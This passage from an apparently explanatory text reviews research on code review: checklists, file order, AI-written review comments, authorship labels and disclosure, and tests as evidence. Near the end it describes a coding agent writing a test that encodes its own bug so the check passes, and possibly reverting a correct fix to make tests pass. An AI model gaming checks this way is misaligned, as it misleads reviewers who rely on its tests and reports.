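
In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist works better when software also reduces how much a reviewer has to remember. They hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and analyzed the results of 67, who reviewed the same three jEdit changes as in the memory experiment. Some had no aid, some had an 18-item checklist, and some had a "guided" version of the checklist. The guided version took them through the code one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant part and showed only the items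 that applied to it.

The guided checklist helped reviewers find more defects in the small change. In one of the two large changes, the plain checklist helped them find a larger share of the defects, and find them faster. Wurzel Gonçalves told the research magazine Horizons that the guided version limits people's freedom to approach a complex task in their own way.

That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. Two checklists, three changes and two measures of performance gave the researchers many chances to find a positive result, and they found no strong relationship overall. Only 16 people were assigned the guided version. Participants in all three groups found few defects, which isn't surprising because most didn't regularly review code and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day.

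Participants who reported a higher mental load also performed better. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that inexperienced reviewers may need to invest more effort to do well. If so, a tool that makes reviewing feel easier won't necessarily improve the review.

Both teams knew which defects were in the code when they wrote their checklists. A real project wouldn't know this, so its checklist would probably help less. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that no review strategy is best everywhere and that checklists may hurt performance on simple tasks.

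### The last file gets less attention

A review tool influences where people look even without a checklist or a warning, because it has to display the files in some order. Most tools use alphabetical order. If the login edit were part of a larger change, a file called `session` would appear well below one called `export`.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the edits, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. The correlation was weak, about −0.2. The researchers then ran an experiment to measure directly how well reviewers found defects.

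Researchers gave 106 people a change with five short files and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. They swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

One was a corner-case defect. Under the documented rules, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing `break`, a command that stops the program from running into the next case. Without it, the program applied the UK shipping rate and then added the default rate.

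| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when its file came last (p = 0.011). The difference wasn't significant for the missing `break` (p = 0.346). On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

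Fregnan and colleagues suggest that file position affected the corner case more because it takes more mental effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the condition and compare the two, whereas an experienced programmer can recognize a missing `break` as a pattern. The `and` in the login edit is more like the corner case, since it looks normal until someone compares it with the intended rule.

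This explanation is reasonable but unproven. Both detection rates fell when the file came last, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate declining attention from an overloaded memory, and Fregnan and colleagues consider both possible.

Reviewers probably won't correct for the effect by themselves. When asked whether a defect's position had affected their ability to find it, 73% of participants said no for the corner case and 76% for the missing `break`.

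Fregnan and colleagues propose displaying the most critical files first, or telling reviewers where to start. Risk scores like Gherald's could supply the order. That would help when the scores are right, but a defective file with a low score would move to the end of the list, where reviewers are less likely to find the defect.

Changing the file order can help reviewers find more defects in some files without missing more in others. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read the tests before the main code found more of the defects in the tests than reviewers who read the tests last. Both groups found the same share of the defects in the main code.

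### Whether a prompt hides other defects

Telling people to look for one kind of problem could make them miss others. The 2021 experiment provides limited evidence of this, as the vacation code also contained an ordinary programming bug. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants found the bug, but nobody reported it in the second review, after the security warning. They may have seen it and considered it irrelevant because the researchers had told them to expect a vulnerability.

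Eight people who missed the unchecked amount said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so they may have stopped looking too soon. But across the whole experiment, people who found the bug were not significantly less likely to find the vulnerability.

*Less is More* can't show whether an instruction to focus on security makes reviewers miss more ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed every problem they knew of from the code except the security flaws. An experiment using code with both security flaws and ordinary bugs could test this.

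A related experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues summarize, gives some reassurance. Reviewers saw an existing comment that pointed out a bug, and it reminded them to check for a kind of bug they didn't usually look for. It didn't make them look for similar bugs and overlook other kinds, which the researchers had expected. However, the comment described a real bug, while comments from an AI reviewer can be wrong.

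## Starting from an AI-written review

An AI reviewer may post a dozen comments before any person opens a change, and some may be wrong or trivial. In a 2024 experiment, developers who started from such a review reported more problems than those who worked alone, but they found no more of the problems the researchers had planted. They also tended to comment on the same places as the AI.

### What an AI reviewer posts

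An AI reviewer is a language model that runs when someone submits a change or asks for a review. It reads the diff and usually some of the surrounding code. For example, in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) describe a tool they built for a Swedish software company. The tool searches for relevant context and gives it to the model.

The model then writes comments, each attached to a block of changed lines. A typical comment describes a weakness and proposes a fix, often as replacement code that the author can apply directly. Some tools also summarize the change or rate each problem's severity. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub figure that Copilot, the company's AI reviewer, accounts for more than one in five reviews on the site.

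A good AI reviewer of the faulty login edit would point to the `and`, explain who stays signed in because of it, and supply the corrected line with `or`. A weaker one might ask for a code comment and a clearer variable name. A person who deals with those two requests may feel they have reviewed the change.

### Three ways to start a review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small complete programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, rather than changes to a larger codebase. The developers had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one were working professionals.

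The researchers planted 48 problems in six programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Only about 14 were functional defects, such as faulty logic. The others, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, made the code harder to maintain.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, developers reviewed the code without help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a "complete" review that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that the reviews were generated automatically. The third condition simulated a future AI reviewer that misses nothing.

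Tufano and colleagues analyzed 24 reviews from each condition:

| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed at the start (mean) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed problems that the reviewer kept (mean) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
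| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments submitted longer lists, but the additions were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra ones that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the extra ones from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments asked for explanations in code that was already fairly clear. GPT-4 also missed a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

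Tufano and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 review helped people find more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They use "high-severity" to mean the planted problems, most of which concerned maintenance, so the result is weaker evidence about dangerous bugs than it seems.

The estimate is also imprecise. The estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on finding a planted problem is almost exactly zero, but a 95% interval based on the standard error runs from about half the odds of finding one to about twice the odds. The researchers warn that the study may have been too small.

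The AI reviews didn't save time either. Reviewing took longer on average with them, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even with the complete review, people had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their own. Developers who had used such a tool for months might check its comments faster, or check fewer of them.

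Confidence hardly differed between the conditions. People who had the complete review were about as sure of their work as people who had typically missed half of the planted problems.

### How AI comments can narrow the search

Anchoring happens when a reviewer keeps searching near the places a tool flagged and pays less attention to the rest of the code. Tufano and colleagues believe this happened in their experiment, and their data provide some support.

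GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Reviewers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%. If they had found half of the remaining problems, they would have reached about 71%. They seem to have found few planted problems beyond those GPT-4 had listed.

Anchoring is one possible reason. Another is that the problems GPT-4 missed were harder than average, in which case people would have missed many of them anyway.

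People who started from an AI review were more likely to comment on the same lines as one another, although a typical review covered about as many lines in each condition. Three people who reviewed the Java number converter without help raised a total of eight problems in places that only one of them mentioned. Three others who started from the GPT-4 review raised only three such problems.

If this pattern holds in practice, it matters most for teams that use two reviewers. A second reviewer is useful partly because they notice different things from the first, which may happen less often if both start from the same list.

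Some of the overlap is automatic, though, because everyone who keeps the same AI comment has commented on the same line, whatever else they read. Comments also don't show everywhere a person looked, since a reviewer may study a line and find nothing wrong with it. A better test would compare only the comments that people added themselves, or track reviewers' eye movements.

The experiment also didn't test the most worrying case, a review that is accurate and thorough but omits one serious bug. The complete review couldn't test this because it listed every planted problem. The researchers didn't add false comments to see whether people would reject them. Reviewers kept most of what GPT-4 wrote, but that shows only that they considered it valid.

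### When the AI finds more than people do

OpenAI got more encouraging results by training a model specifically to criticize code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe the work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They wanted to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI uses those ratings to train its models, so if contractors overlook bugs, the models may learn to write more of them.

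OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least some of the time. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

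McAleese and colleagues also gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft. They tested these teams on code with bugs that contractors had previously caught in ChatGPT's answers:

| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Least complete | Fewest |
| Person with CriticGPT | Much more complete than a person alone | Between the other two |
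| CriticGPT alone | About as complete as the team | Most |

OpenAI's contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly removed false claims and contributed little to finding bugs. Similarly, in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the final reviews contained few planted problems that GPT-4 had missed. OpenAI's contractors gained more from the AI than those reviewers did because CriticGPT was much better than the contractors at finding bugs.

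People who started from an AI-written review also reported more invented problems than people working alone. An author who believes a false report may change code that was correct. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. They could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would help people most.

Their code samples were also short, and no change spanned several files. The bugs people inserted also differ from those a model makes naturally, which the contractors found easier to spot.

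Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. So did *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), in which ChatGPT-4 proposed about 2.4 times as many improvements as human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the problems the humans had raised. Current models appear to find more, judging by GitHub's own test of AI reviewers.

Starting from a better AI review should help people catch more defects because the review will contain more of them. It's less clear whether people will still look for the ones it misses. Someone who has seen an AI reviewer be right 50 times in a row has less reason to keep searching. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgment.

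### What authors do with the comments

GitHub records cover newer AI reviewers and show how people respond to review comments, but not how many defects the reviews miss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations.

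Zhong and colleagues found that code authors adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. For suggestions about defects, the figures were 16.7% and 53.7%. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the code author changed the line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the project merged the result.

Such a large difference probably partly reflects worse suggestions from AI reviewers. But people proposed code in only 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers, so they may have saved their suggestions for simple fixes they were sure about. Authors also often need a human reviewer's approval, which gives them a reason to do what that person asks, while they can usually ignore an AI reviewer without consequence.

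The gap is smaller on a broader measure. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related code change without any discussion with an AI. When AI reviewers commented on human-written code, 24.5% led to a related change without a reply from anyone.

Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since an author can fix a problem without discussing it. But it means that AI reviews rarely include the discussion in which people work out what a change is supposed to do. Human reviewers used 31% of their opening comments on human-written code to try to understand the code or the reasons for it, while over 95% of AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement.

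*Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) argues that AI reviewers should also ask questions, respond to explanations and hand a decision to a person when necessary. On the login edit, an AI reviewer unsure of the rule could ask, "Should a session end when either limit passes, or only when both have?" That question would probably expose the error even if the AI didn't know the answer.

### Whether "resolved" means fixed

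Companies often judge an AI reviewer by the share of its comments that developers resolve. On GitHub, resolving a comment means clicking a button that closes the discussion. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted these clicks for 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects:

| AI reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
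| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

These rates are far higher than the 16.6% that Zhong and colleagues report, but the two studies measure different things. An author can resolve a comment after fixing the code in a different way, or because they disagree with the comment and want to hide it. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

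It can also make comments look less useful than they were. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice but never marked the comment as resolved. In another 112, the developer said that the code was intentional, and in 67 the AI was wrong. These discussions may not be typical, because developers replied to only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments.

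Developers resolved or otherwise acted on 75.5% of comments that included ready-made code, compared with 64.6% of the rest. That could be because those comments were better, or because accepting a fix takes less effort than writing one.

Even a real fix may be incomplete, or a later edit may undo it. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The author first reformats the code, which makes the comment appear outdated although nothing has been fixed. The next version rejects −3 but still accepts zero. The third version works correctly, but the fourth accepts invalid quantities again because someone changed another function that the code relies on.

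Alenezi argues that a claim that a problem is resolved should name the version of the code it applies to and include evidence that someone can inspect. He proposes a procedure called REVAL, which works in three steps:

1. Someone turns the reviewer's comment into one or more tests.
2. The software runs the tests and records which parts of the code the result depends on.
3. If any of those parts change, the software runs the tests again.

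Alenezi tried this on 441 artificial problems in small Python programs. A simple rule that treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed was wrong in 72.9% of cases where the problem remained. The match with Copilot's 72.9% is a coincidence. REVAL wrongly marked 11% to 13% of those cases as resolved, depending on how the tests were written. It reached the same decisions as rerunning every test on every version, with 34% fewer test runs. Because the programs were artificial, these figures don't show how often comments on GitHub are wrongly marked as resolved.

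The procedure also depends on good tests. Suppose a reviewer of the login edit writes, "A session that has been idle for 40 minutes should end, even if it is only an hour old." In response, the author deletes the 12-hour condition and keeps only the 30-minute one. A test based on the comment would pass, as would both original tests, but a user who keeps clicking would still never be signed out.

### When to show the AI's review

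Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the AI's comments. The AI can then catch some of what the reviewers missed without influencing where they look. The researchers didn't test this order, and it won't save time, but it's a sensible precaution for code where a missed defect would be serious.

In a field experiment by Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson, developers at WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI assistant on real work. One presented a finished review at the start, and the other waited for the reviewer to ask questions. Developers generally preferred the finished review, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

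The experiment measured developers' opinions of the assistant, not how many defects they found. An AI review shown at the start directs reviewers' attention, which can feel helpful but may also cause anchoring. One compromise would be to show it immediately for routine changes, but for critical ones only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments.

Heander and colleagues propose a more gradual approach for large AI-written changes that affect several files. They designed it with 17 practitioners, most of them software engineers. The reviewer would begin with an overview of the change, including an explanation of why the AI made it, and then examine one file at a time, with risk ratings for files and individual lines. Finally, the reviewer would go through the change in "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that can be applied without breaking the program or its tests.

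An AI "judge" would mark possible problems with red, yellow or green lights. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that these verdicts come from a language model and are uncertain. They suggest using the verdicts to direct attention, not to decide whether to merge. The green lights are riskier, because a reviewer who skims everything marked green will miss any problem the judge missed.

The risk ratings are also untested. In the practitioners' sketches, code that people have rarely changed counts as riskier. Unlike Gherald, this rule doesn't account for past bugs, so it would rate the login file and the export file in the earlier example as equally risky.

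To evaluate the design, the researchers showed an animated demonstration to people who use AI tools for software development and asked for their opinions. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 35% had taken part in the earlier workshops.

The three stages scored between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, with the chunks rated highest. Most respondents (72%) said they would use such a tool, and 63% thought it would help them make better merge decisions. None of them reviewed any code with it, so the survey can't show whether it would help them find more defects. The same share, 63%, expected reviews to take less effort than with their current tools, but developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment saved no time even when they started from a list of every planted problem.

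## Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

An authorship label marks a change, or part of one, as the work of a person or an AI system. It doesn't point to any particular line, as an AI reviewer's comments do. Reviewers say they are much stricter with changes they believe an AI wrote. In most experiments, though, the label made little or no difference to whether people accepted code or how they rated its author. The exception is a small study in which people who knew an AI had written the code fixed more of its bugs.

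### What reviewers say they would do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Most (61.1%) said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change, while 27.6% said they require about the same and 11.3% less. Distrust was also common among people who had reviewed many AI-written changes. They trusted such changes only slightly more than people who had reviewed few.

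One question described a change with a part that was probably fine but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time:

| What the reviewer would usually do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and write down the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block it until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

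All of these differences except the last were statistically significant.

This caution would help a reviewer who had doubts about the faulty login edit. But the question is useful only to a reviewer who already knows which part is uncertain. Someone who doesn't notice the `and` will have no doubts about it, so being strict about resolving doubts won't help them catch the error.

For complicated logic, respondents chose about three checking methods whether an AI or a human wrote the code, but the mix differed. More would run or inspect the tests on an AI-written change (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for a human-written one), and more would rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5%, compared with 11.1%). Fewer would ask for clarification (50.0%, compared with 70.9%), perhaps because the person who prompted the AI may not know the answer.

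Fewer would also work through the logic in their heads (46.2% and 56.4%). This is odd, because over half said reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough to approve an AI-written change. Some reviewers may be setting themselves a standard they don't expect to meet.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* comes from the same team and also reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so it isn't independent confirmation. It compares people's willingness to proceed without an explanation across eight types of change. For added tests, 81 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change and 39 were more willing. For refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), 146 were less willing and 21 were more willing. The paper presents these differences as upper bounds. The extra caution about refactoring seems reasonable, since agents working on Python projects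 introduced breaking changes roughly twice as often when they restructured existing code.

These answers describe what people think of AI-written changes in general, not how they respond to a label. Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who gave reasons, 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 47 mentioned problems with ownership or communication, and 42 mentioned the size or number of changes. Labeling a three-line edit from a colleague who understands it creates none of these problems.

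### Changing only the label

Records of real reviews have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more suspicious of it, or the code may have needed more work. Studies also disagree on whether projects accept agents' changes less often than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists several that found lower acceptance rates for agents, and one that found higher rates for Claude and Codex. It also notes that a fast merge could reflect either confidence or a superficial review.

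Researchers have to assign a label themselves to isolate its effect. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed changes attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted changes attributed to the machine less often, but Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The machine was an automated repair tool that predates the current generation of AI systems, so reviewers might respond differently to the name of a modern agent.

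A lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because reviewers might be rejecting more good code. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by taking into account whether the code was correct. The study looked at code revisions, small edits proposed in response to a review comment. On GitHub, a person can accept such an edit with one click.

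For example, a reviewer of the login edit might write that an idle session should end after 30 minutes. A colleague or an AI system then proposes replacement code, and somebody has to decide whether it solves the problem. Singh and colleagues gave 385 participants a decision of this kind as part of a larger review. They varied whether the surrounding code was simple or complex and whether the label credited a person or an AI. They then counted three outcomes:

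- **Appropriate compliance:** accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one.
- **Over-compliance:** accepting an incorrect revision.
- **Under-compliance:** rejecting a correct revision.

If the AI label made people more suspicious of everything, over-compliance should fall and under-compliance should rise. If it made them more discerning, both should fall. The researchers found no statistically supported effect of the label on review outcomes. The effect may not be zero, but a study of 385 people would probably have detected a very large one.

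People accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, and there was no good evidence that this effect depended on the label. A team that wants fewer bad approvals may therefore gain more by asking an agent to split up or simplify a change than by adding a notice that the agent wrote it.

Disclosure could also affect how reviewers see the author. A study by Gai and colleagues found that disclosing AI use lowered ratings of competence by about a third of a standard deviation. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) later estimated an effect about one fifteenth that size, based on 1,341 reviews of three code samples, and it was not significant (p = 0.759). Disclosure also had no significant effect on ratings of the programmer's laziness or the code's effectiveness, although the author's seniority did bias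 the reviews.

Some participants may have missed the disclosure. The researchers didn't ask whether people had noticed it, so they searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI. They found mentions in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 comments on code without it. Some people had evidently noticed the label, but the other 210 comments on labelled code could have come from people who missed it or from people who didn't care about it.

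### When people had to repair the code

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for labels. The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management program. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written parts of each project from prompts chosen because they led it to make mistakes. In the zoo program, for instance, the code that created a lion gave it feathers.

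The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. Everyone then had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the bugs, and could use Copilot.

| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.39 | 5.60 | 0.042 |
| Total time with eyes fixed on the code or text | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.050 |
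| Searches and jumps through the code, per project | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot, per project | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

People who were told that an AI wrote the code repaired, on average, about one and a half more of the 12 bugs than those who weren't. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

The groups were small, and the researchers compared more than a dozen measures. None of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Still, most of them are consistent with the plausible idea that people worked harder and searched more widely when they knew the code came from an AI.

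The label was also more informative than it would be in an ordinary review, because the comments in the code were mostly the prompts that had produced it. Informed participants could compare what someone had asked for with what Copilot had written. Tang and colleagues believe that they did, and the informed group did spend 28% less time reading the separate instructions. The paper also cites as evidence the informed group's higher ratio of time on code to time on comments, but a higher ratio would mean relatively less attention to the prompts. The ratio may have been labeled the wrong way round.

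Copilot use could explain part of the gain. Informed participants used Copilot almost twice as often, and some people in the study preferred to delete bad code and rewrite it. Rewriting is a good way to repair a calculator, but a reviewer who can only comment on someone else's change can't do it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Suspicion can help someone repairing code, because they can run the program, follow a variable through several files and try another fix. Someone deciding whether to accept a one-click revision may be just as suspicious but not act on it, because they have less to explore and an easy way to finish. Even if they reject the revision, that helps only if it was wrong.

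Every part that Tang's participants had to repair contained a bug, so extra suspicion couldn't hurt their performance. Singh and colleagues included correct revisions, and most changes in real reviews are probably sound.

Another reason may be that Tang's participants learned more from the label. The log entries printed in the paper date from the autumn of 2022, and 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot. Of the 14 who weren't told that an AI had written the code, 11 said they hadn't realized it. A developer in 2026 may assume that an AI was involved in almost any change, and so learn little from a label.

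The label also gives reviewers little idea of what to look for, unlike an instruction to focus on security. Only reviewers who know how AI-written code tends to fail can work out from the label what to check. Some of Tang's participants said they would check the logic more carefully than the syntax, but they based this on their experience with a 2022 model.

### How a change gets its label

A reviewer usually can't identify AI-written code by looking at it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such code has no stable visual signature, so somebody has to record its origin when they create or submit it. One common method is a commit trailer, a line at the end of the message that accompanies a saved edit:

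```text
Add a 30-minute inactivity limit

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent 2.1
```

Each way of recording origin can leave gaps or mislead people:

| Source of the label | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | The tool or the contributor adds a line that names the tool | The contributor deletes the line, or it disappears when someone combines several commits into one |
| Disclosure field | The contributor answers a question about AI use when submitting the change | People forget, lie or disagree about how much help counts |
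| Tool account | The agent submits the change from its own account | A person has rewritten the code, or someone submits an agent's code from a personal account |

A missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the code, so the audit by Gao and colleagues probably undercounted AI-assisted changes. Suppose that 40 of a project's 100 changes are AI-assisted and contributors disclose half of them. Then 20 changes have a label, and 20 of the 80 unlabelled changes are also AI-assisted. A reviewer who checks unlabelled changes less carefully because they assume people wrote them would be wrong about one in four.

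A label can also be accurate and still mislead. An agent might write the login edit correctly, with `or`, and the contributor might then change it to `and` while tidying up. Labeling the change AI-assisted would be accurate, but the contributor introduced the bug. Labeling individual lines would help, but only if the labels survived later edits and the merge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labeling the smallest unit of code whose recorded origin will survive the project's normal workflow, and warns that records lost on the way to the merge create a "confident but incomplete history".

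### What projects require

Projects' AI policies require human involvement more often than disclosure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes an earlier survey by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

Some projects restrict or reject AI-generated contributions because of concerns about origin, quality or accountability. Others allow them but make the human contributor responsible for understanding, checking, disclosing and maintaining the code. Under the second kind of policy, adding the right trailer to the login edit meets only part of the requirement if the contributor can't explain what happens to a session after 40 idle minutes.

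Explicit AI policies may encourage people to disclose AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Chen and colleagues that links these policies to more disclosure and richer discussion during review. But maintainers who write such policies may already give reviews more attention, so the policies may not have caused the difference.

### Whether disclosure is worth the cost

If reviewers did what they told Rahman and colleagues they would do, a contributor who disclosed AI use would be more than twice as likely to have a doubtful change blocked as one who deleted the trailer and passed the code off as their own. The people most willing to hide their AI use would get the easiest reviews. Contributors may stop disclosing as soon as they expect such a penalty, even if they have seen no proof of it.

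The experiments suggest that the actual penalty is smaller. Singh and colleagues found no supported effect on decisions, and the 2026 experiment found none on ratings of the author's competence or laziness. The practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* didn't reject AI-written changes on principle either. They said their willingness to review one depended on things like its scope, how well the contributor had tested it and whether someone would take responsibility for it after the merge. These findings don't rule out a penalty in a particular project, especially for a newcomer nobody there knows.

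Labels are more useful after review than for finding defects during it. If the login edit causes a security incident six months later, a record of which agent wrote it would help the team look for similar mistakes in that agent's other changes. Teams also need labels to learn whether AI-written changes fail more often than human-written ones in their own codebase.

Incomplete labels would distort that comparison. In the example with 100 changes, suppose 10% of AI-assisted changes and 5% of human-written ones are defective. The defect rate would be 10% for labeled changes but 6.25% for unlabeled ones, because a quarter of the unlabeled changes are also AI-assisted. The measured gap would be 3.75 percentage points instead of 5. If careful contributors were more likely to disclose, AI-written code could look safer than it is.

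Naming the tool is not enough to establish accountability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes between where code came from and who is answerable for it, and reviewers seem to care more about the second. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.5% of respondents said the expertise of the person prompting the AI affects their initial trust, while 32.3% said the tool's reputation does. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI-written changes for 29.3% of respondents, and human-written changes for 14.6%. A disclosure field where contributors state which cases they checked and who will fix the code if it breaks would address these concerns more directly than a trailer.

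The contributor could also include the request they gave the agent. For the login edit, it might have read "end the session after 30 idle minutes or 12 hours, whichever comes first". With that sentence next to the code, a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the `and`. Nobody has tested this in code review. Long conversations with an agent would be tedious to read, but stating the intended behavior in one sentence would take little effort.

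Projects worried about a penalty could record AI use at submission but hide it from reviewers until they finish a first pass. This would keep the label from influencing that first reading while preserving the record for later analysis. But it would also lose any extra care of the kind that Tang and colleagues observed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that teams compare equivalent reviews with and without disclosure, using their own tools and review queue. A team could do this by showing the label to a random half of reviewers and giving everyone a mix of sound and defective changes.

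## Passing tests as evidence that a change is right

Reviewers rely heavily on tests to judge whether a change works, and many say they are more likely to run or inspect them when an AI wrote the code. But passing tests is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. It estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of them, even after adjusting for how often they reject good human code.

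### What a pass establishes

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one chosen input. It doesn't show what the code does with other inputs, or that the expected result was right.

The faulty login edit came with two passing tests, and neither covered a session that had passed only one of its two limits. Suppose the maintainer spots this gap and asks for a test with a session that is one hour old and has been idle for 40 minutes. The agent works out the expected result by reading its own code, and adds this:

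```python
def test_recent_login_stays_signed_in():
    session = Session(started=NOW - ONE_HOUR,
                      last_active=NOW - FORTY_MINUTES)
    assert not session_expired(session, NOW)
```

The last line requires the session to still be open. Under the team's rule it should have ended ten minutes ago, so the test is wrong in the same way as the code, and it passes. The maintainer sees the case they asked for with a green tick next to it. If somebody later corrects the `and` to `or`, this test will fail, and an agent told to get the tests passing might put the `and` back.

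Language models often make this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after seeing code that contained a bug. On average, only 2.98% of their tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected version, as a useful test for that bug should. Reasoning models tended to write more tests in which the buggy behavior counted as correct.

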